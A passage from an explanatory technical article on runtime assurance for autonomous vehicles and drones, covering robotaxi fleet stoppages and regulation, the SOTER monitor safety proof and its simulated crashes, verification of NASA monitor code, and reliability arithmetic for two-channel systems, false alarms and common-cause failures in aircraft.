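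A car stopped in traffic can also run out of charge, as about a dozen Waymo cars did in gridlock on 4 July 2026. Like a hovering drone, a stationary car can hold only as long as its battery lasts, although it uses much less power. If a car has 6 kilowatt-hours left and its computers and air conditioning use 3 kilowatts, it can wait for two hours. After that it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. The car's battery reserve should cover a long delay as well as the distance to the charger, and the car should leave for the charger before the roads fill up.

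A fleet operator can reduce these risks by monitoring the number of stopped cars. When that number rises in one area, the operator can stop sending cars there and direct those that still work to suitable parking places. Installing new software on a few cars at a time limits how many a faulty update can stop. The operator should also check that there is enough room for several cars to stop. Kröger and Brettin note that a shoulder that can hold one stopped car may be too short for several.

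### What operators and regulators changed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still after a collision like the one in San Francisco, where the car had moved afterward and dragged the pedestrian. The new behavior still depended on the car classifying the collision correctly.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in groups. It later announced that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals with fewer requests for help. In the table above, halving the requests reduces the number of waiting cars from about 300 to 48, so even a modest drop in requests should shorten the queue considerably. But the cars would have to make more decisions correctly without help, and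 remote staff would have fewer chances to correct their mistakes.

A California law passed in 2024 lets emergency officials tell a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area. From July 2026, the company has two minutes after receiving the message to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Such a message could have helped at the Austin shooting if officials had sent it early enough and the car could still drive. It can't clear cars that have lost their connection or run out of charge.

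The UN regulation requires manufacturers to report certain events after vehicles enter service, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the regulation does not require a report if the vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place, or if it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. If 100 robotaxis each completed a stop in a fast lane, the manufacturer might not have to report any of those stops under that heading.

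The UN group also lists remote assistance for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, even though delays in it contributed to the San Francisco blockages. Consumer Reports wants US crash and incident reports to state whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre, whether remote staff were involved, and how far the fleet drove. Regulators would also need the time and place of every stop, because a list of separate incidents may not show that they happened together.

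## What the design guarantees and on which assumptions

Runtime assurance guarantees that a vehicle never leaves its safety envelope, whatever command the primary controller outputs, provided that the vehicle starts in a recoverable state and several assumptions hold. Each assumption supports a particular step in the proof.

### The safety theorem

Let *E* be the safety envelope and *R* the recoverable set, which lies inside it. De Niza and colleagues define such a set by one property: from every state in *R*, the vehicle has at least one command that leads to another state in *R* by the next cycle. The fallback controller has to supply that command. If *s*ₖ is the state at the start of cycle *k*, the theorem is:

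if *s*₀ is in *R*, then *s*ₖ is in *R*, and therefore in *E*, for every *k*

The proof uses induction. It shows that the statement is true at the start, and that if it is true for any one cycle, it is true for the next.

1. At the start, *s*₀ is in *R* by assumption. For the delivery drone, this could mean standing on its launch pad.
2. Suppose *s*ₖ is in *R*. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would lead. If the predicted state is in *R*, the monitor passes the command on, and *s*ₖ₊₁ is in *R*.
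3. If the predicted state is outside *R*, the monitor sends the fallback controller's command instead. Because *s*ₖ is in *R*, that command leads to a state in *R*, so *s*ₖ₊₁ is again in *R*.

The primary controller's command takes effect only after the monitor has checked where it would lead. The proof therefore holds whether that controller is a neural network, a faulty program or a person.

This version covers only the moments when cycles begin, and a drone could hit something in between. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove a version for continuous time in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. Under the fallback controller, the vehicle never leaves their safe set, so that set corresponds to *R*. The monitor runs every *Δ* seconds and lets the primary controller continue only if no command could take the vehicle out of the safe set within 2*Δ*.

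The monitor has to check two periods ahead because the fallback controller needs time to start. Suppose the period *Δ* is 0.1 seconds. At time 0, the monitor calculates that the drone cannot leave the safe set before 0.2 seconds. At 0.1 seconds, it calculates that the drone might leave within the next 0.2 seconds, so it switches to the fallback controller. The earlier result still guarantees safety until 0.2 seconds, which gives the fallback controller 0.1 seconds to send its first command. If the monitor checked only one period ahead, the guarantee would expire at the moment of the switch.

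A large system can use several of these monitors. Desai and colleagues gave their surveillance drone separate monitors for route planning, route following and the battery. The battery monitor orders a landing if the worst possible drain over the next two periods could leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. A theorem guarantees that the drone satisfies all the limits together as long as the monitored parts control different outputs. It does not cover parts that have to switch at the same time, a case the team left for later work.

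### What breaks when an assumption fails

Earlier examples show how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle starts in *R* | The fallback controller may have no safe command | Someone turns the monitor on when a fast drone is already too close to its fence |
| The vehicle model is correct | A command that passes the check leads out of *R* | The wheeled robot strayed 11.4 metres from its path, despite a 1-metre limit |
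| The state estimate is true | The monitor makes the right decision for the wrong place | The simulated drone landed 31.6 metres from its destination |
| The list of hazards is complete | The vehicle comes to harm inside its envelope | The test F-16 lost speed, which none of its limits covered |
| The monitor runs on time | An unchecked or outdated command stays in force | The solver for the indoor drone's geofence sometimes ran too long |
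| The fallback controller and actuators work | The monitor switches, but the vehicle does not recover | Hitomi's thrusters had the wrong settings |

Real vehicles always differ somewhat from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant difference invalidates the guarantee. Designers can allow for a limited error, as the geofence margin does for wind drift. The proof then holds only for wind within that limit, and only if the fallback controller can handle it too.

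The vehicle can detect a late monitor with a timer and may detect a bad position with a second sensor, but it has no onboard means of detecting a hazard missing from the list.

### Safety without completing the mission

The theorem guarantees only safety, so a drone that never takes off satisfies it, as does a monitor that never switches to the primary controller. Desai and colleagues therefore also require that, from every safe state, the fallback controller eventually bring the vehicle far enough inside the safe set for the primary controller to take over again. The safety proof does not use this condition, but without it a drone could hover safely beside its fence until the battery monitor made it land.

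Even with this condition, the drone may not complete its mission. The primary controller could repeatedly take over, fly back to the same limit and be switched out again. Guaranteeing delivery would require evidence about the primary controller, which the safety theorem is designed not to need.

Desai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a drone flying between four points. With only the primary controller, the trip took 10 seconds on average but could end in a collision. It took 24 seconds with only the fallback controller and 14 seconds when the monitor switched between the two.

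### SOTER's simulated flights

Desai and colleagues also ran the whole system in a simulator for 104 hours. The drone flew about 1,505 kilometres between random points in a small city, with the primary controllers in charge more than 96% of the time. A fallback controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the monitor triggered the switch, but the fallback controller did not run in time. The proof assumes that it runs within one period, but the software relied on ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee this. The fallback controller failed in 24% of the cases where the drone needed it if the 109 takeovers exclude the 34 crashes, and in 31% if they include them.

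Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, designed to run programs by fixed deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they had not tested one. The simulations also assumed accurate position estimates, stationary obstacles at known positions and no wind, so they provide little evidence about those assumptions. A later version, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), lets developers reuse much of the software for other robots, but they still have to build the monitored parts for each application and check the theorem's conditions again.

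De Niza and colleagues explain how one program can delay another on a shared processor. Suppose a sensor program needs 2 of every 10 milliseconds, the monitor 5 of every 20 and the route planner 20 of every 100. Together they use 65% of the processor. Liu and Layland proved that if programs that repeat more often have priority and the total stays below about 69%, each program finishes before it is due to run again. But if a bug makes the sensor program use all 10 milliseconds, the monitor never runs.

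A time budget prevents this, because the operating system stops the sensor program after its 2 milliseconds. The other programs then run on time, though the sensor program's result may still be late. If the steering program is late, the vehicle needs the safe default command described earlier. The designer also has to decide whether to discard the late command when it arrives, because the program calculated it from old readings.

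### Proving that the monitor's code is correct

Even if the monitor's design is correct, its code may contain mistakes. NASA engineers write some monitors in Copilot, a language for stating conditions on sensor readings over time, and a compiler translates these conditions into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves that the C code for a particular monitor matches the Copilot description.

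This proof is also an induction over cycles. The tool shows that the code's memory matches the description at the start, and that if they match before a cycle, the code and the description raise the same alarms during the cycle and the memory still matches afterwards. For a thermostat that averages five temperature readings, an automatic solver had to confirm 5 conditions for the start and 44 for the cycle. Thirty of the 44 ruled out reading or writing outside the stored list of temperatures.

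While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. In one case, a function for finding a number's sign returned 1 instead of 0 when the input was zero. The developers have since fixed these bugs. The team has also verified monitors that NASA's Langley Research Center flew on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

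The proof leaves several things for engineers to establish in other ways:

- The description may specify the wrong condition, and the code would then match it faithfully.
- The tool trusts Clang, the program that translates the C code into the form it analyses. It analyses a version without optimisation, while engineers may install an optimised one.
- For calculations with decimal fractions, the tool normally checks only that the description and the code apply the same operations in the same order. It does not check whether rounding makes the result too inaccurate.
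- Engineers write the function that responds to an alarm, and the proof assumes that this function does not corrupt the monitor's memory.
- The proof does not cover running time. For the NASA drones, the team used randomised tests and measurements to check that time and memory use stayed within bounds.

A correct monitor would therefore not have prevented SOTER's crashes, because the monitor had already made the right decision. But such a proof gives engineers reason to believe that the monitor's code has no faults of the kinds the proof covers, which matters when they estimate how often the whole design will fail.

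### The chance that both parts fail

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) begins with a problem at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

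As with the gate's checks, multiplying two failure rates underestimates how often both systems fail if their errors are related. Errors can be related even without a shared fault. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each system fails in 10% of these but never in the others. Each fails once in 1,000 situations, so multiplying gives one double failure in a million. But even if the two fail independently within the difficult situations, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of all situations, or one in 10,000. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers cannot assume independent failures.

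Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple part has any relevant fault at all, instead of how often it fails. They call a part perfect if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it ran. With the primary controller as the complex part and the monitor as the simple one, their argument is:

P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails and monitor is imperfect)

= P(primary fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

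The inequality holds because a perfect monitor never misses a dangerous failure, and the calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect monitor, meaning one with a fault, misses every one. The probabilities can then be multiplied because whether the monitor is imperfect does not depend on the situation the vehicle meets, although a difficult situation does make an imperfect monitor more likely to fail.

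This reasoning assumes that the two probabilities are known. In practice, safety assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. If the primary controller fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may suspect the same misunderstanding in the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that a shared problem defeats both:

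P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P(primary fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for the primary part and 1 in 100 for the imperfection of the simple part. The total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. If the other two probabilities fell to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Improving the two parts further would then barely lower the total unless the engineers also reduced the shared problems.

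Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* offers an alternative for linked estimates, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the primary part fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance of an imperfect monitor is below 1 in 10,000. They can then be at least 85% confident that both fail together less than once in 100 million demands. There is up to a 15% chance that the true figure is worse, possibly much worse.

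These calculations omit some important causes of failure. For a vehicle, the simple part has to include the switch and the fallback controller, because a perfect monitor can't help if the recovery fails. Littlewood and Rushby also leave out hardware faults for simplicity. When they wrote, nobody had experience in estimating the probability that a program is perfect, so the 1 in 100 figure is a judgement.

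A monitor that works as specified can also check the wrong condition. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the main flight displays temporarily went blank during the recovery attempt.

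### Harm from the fallback itself

Flight 903 shows that a false refusal can cause harm, so the total harm depends on more than the dangers that the monitor misses. Let *r* be the number of dangerous situations per hour, *c* the share that the monitor catches, *f* the number of false refusals per hour, and *h* the chance that a fallback causes harm. There are two sources of harm:

- The monitor misses *r*(1 − *c*) dangerous situations per hour. Assume that each causes harm.
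- The vehicle starts *rc* fallbacks per hour for real dangers and *f* for false ones. A share *h* of these causes harm.

Adding the two gives

harm rate = *r*(1 − *c*) + (*rc* + *f*)*h*

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is one dangerous situation per 10,000 hours (*r* = 0.0001), the monitor catches 99% of them, and it makes one false refusal per 100 hours (*f* = 0.01). Without a monitor, the harm rate would be 0.0001 per hour. With one, it depends heavily on the fallback:

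| False refusals per hour | Harm per hour if *h* = 0.001 | Harm per hour if *h* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000012 | 0.000005 |

In the top row, the monitor reduces harm by about 90% if one fallback in 1,000 causes harm, but doubles it if one in 50 does. The monitor breaks even when

*h* = *rc*/(*rc* + *f*)

which is just under 1% here. False refusals outnumber real dangers by about 100 to 1, so most of the harm comes from fallbacks that nobody needed. With *h* = 0.001, raising the share of dangers caught from 99% to 99.9% would reduce total harm by only about 8%, while halving the false refusals would reduce it by about 45%.

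The formula uses the same *h* for real and false alarms, although recovery is usually harder when the danger is real. In SOTER's simulations, the monitor ordered the switch before every crash, yet the fallback controller failed in about a quarter of the cases or more. With a separate chance of harm for real dangers, *h*₁, and for false refusals, *h*₂, the formula becomes

harm rate = *r*(1 − *c*) + *rch*₁ + *fh*₂

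If *h*₁ is 0.25 and *h*₂ is 0.001, with the other numbers as in the top row, the harm rate is about 0.000036 per hour. That is lower than with no monitor, but about three times the rate when *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0.001.

Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar formula for a monitored system, which weights missed dangers and false alarms by how serious their consequences are. They conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is low enough to greatly reduce the risk from missed dangers. If false alarms have serious consequences, the chance may have to be as low as 1 in a million, because the monitor itself introduces this risk. A gentler fallback or extensive testing without a false alarm can relax that requirement.

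A worse primary controller also creates more dangerous situations. The 2017 edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* treats repeated takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the primary controller is not working properly. An operator should investigate them even if every recovery succeeds.

### Common-cause failures

*C* is the probability of faults that defeat the primary controller and its protection together. A mistake in a shared requirement was one cause of a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel.

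Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the tanks, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps, but the health test did not account for this fault. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer discarded that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The backup alarm therefore depended on the same flawed measure of a computer's health. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

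Shared sensor processing can have a similar effect. Littlewood and Rushby describe an accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, on 7 October 2008. A poor method of removing false spikes from the angle-of-attack readings caused the accident. Airbus flight controls include backup software of a different design, but this step had no such backup.

Designers can look for common causes by listing everything that the primary controller, monitor and fallback controller share:

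| Shared part | How one fault can defeat both | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The same wrong position misleads the primary controller and the monitor | Add a sensor that works on a different physical principle |
| Power | One failed battery or cable stops both | Give the fallback controller and the actuators it needs a separate supply |
| Clock | If the clock stops, old data look new to both | Compare it with a separate clock |
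| Processor or operating system | A crash or overload stops both | Use a separate computer, or at least separate compartments and time budgets |
| Software and settings | Both contain the same mistake | Use a simpler, different design, and simulate a full recovery after every change |
| Requirements | Both carry out the same wrong instruction | Derive the monitor's checks from the hazards, not from the primary controller's specification |

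A remedy has to cover the whole path from sensor to actuator. A second battery for the delivery drone's monitor would not help if the motors lost power. Two satellite receivers from different manufacturers can accept the same false signal. Identical software can be a common cause of failure across a fleet, and it is one possible explanation for the robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan.

The shared parts can account for most of the total risk. For example, suppose the primary controller causes one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The monitor then misses at most one failure per million hours. If a shared sensor also misleads both once per 100,000 hours, the total is up to 11 failures per million hours, 10 of them from the sensor. A perfect monitor would still leave those 10.

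Writing the software twice is a less certain remedy. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight controls that used different designs were in service for a long time without any apparent critical failure. But experiments on separately written programs show that the benefit varies, so nobody can tell from the average how much a particular vehicle gains. A monitor that checks a different kind of condition is less likely to repeat the primary controller's mistake.

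Separate sensors and monitors can also disagree more often, which increases false refusals. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers suppressed the independent fuel alarm to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the levels more accurately. After the emergency, the investigators recommended that the alarm always work. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This would have shown the problem much earlier in the flight, and they expect it to cause few false alarms.
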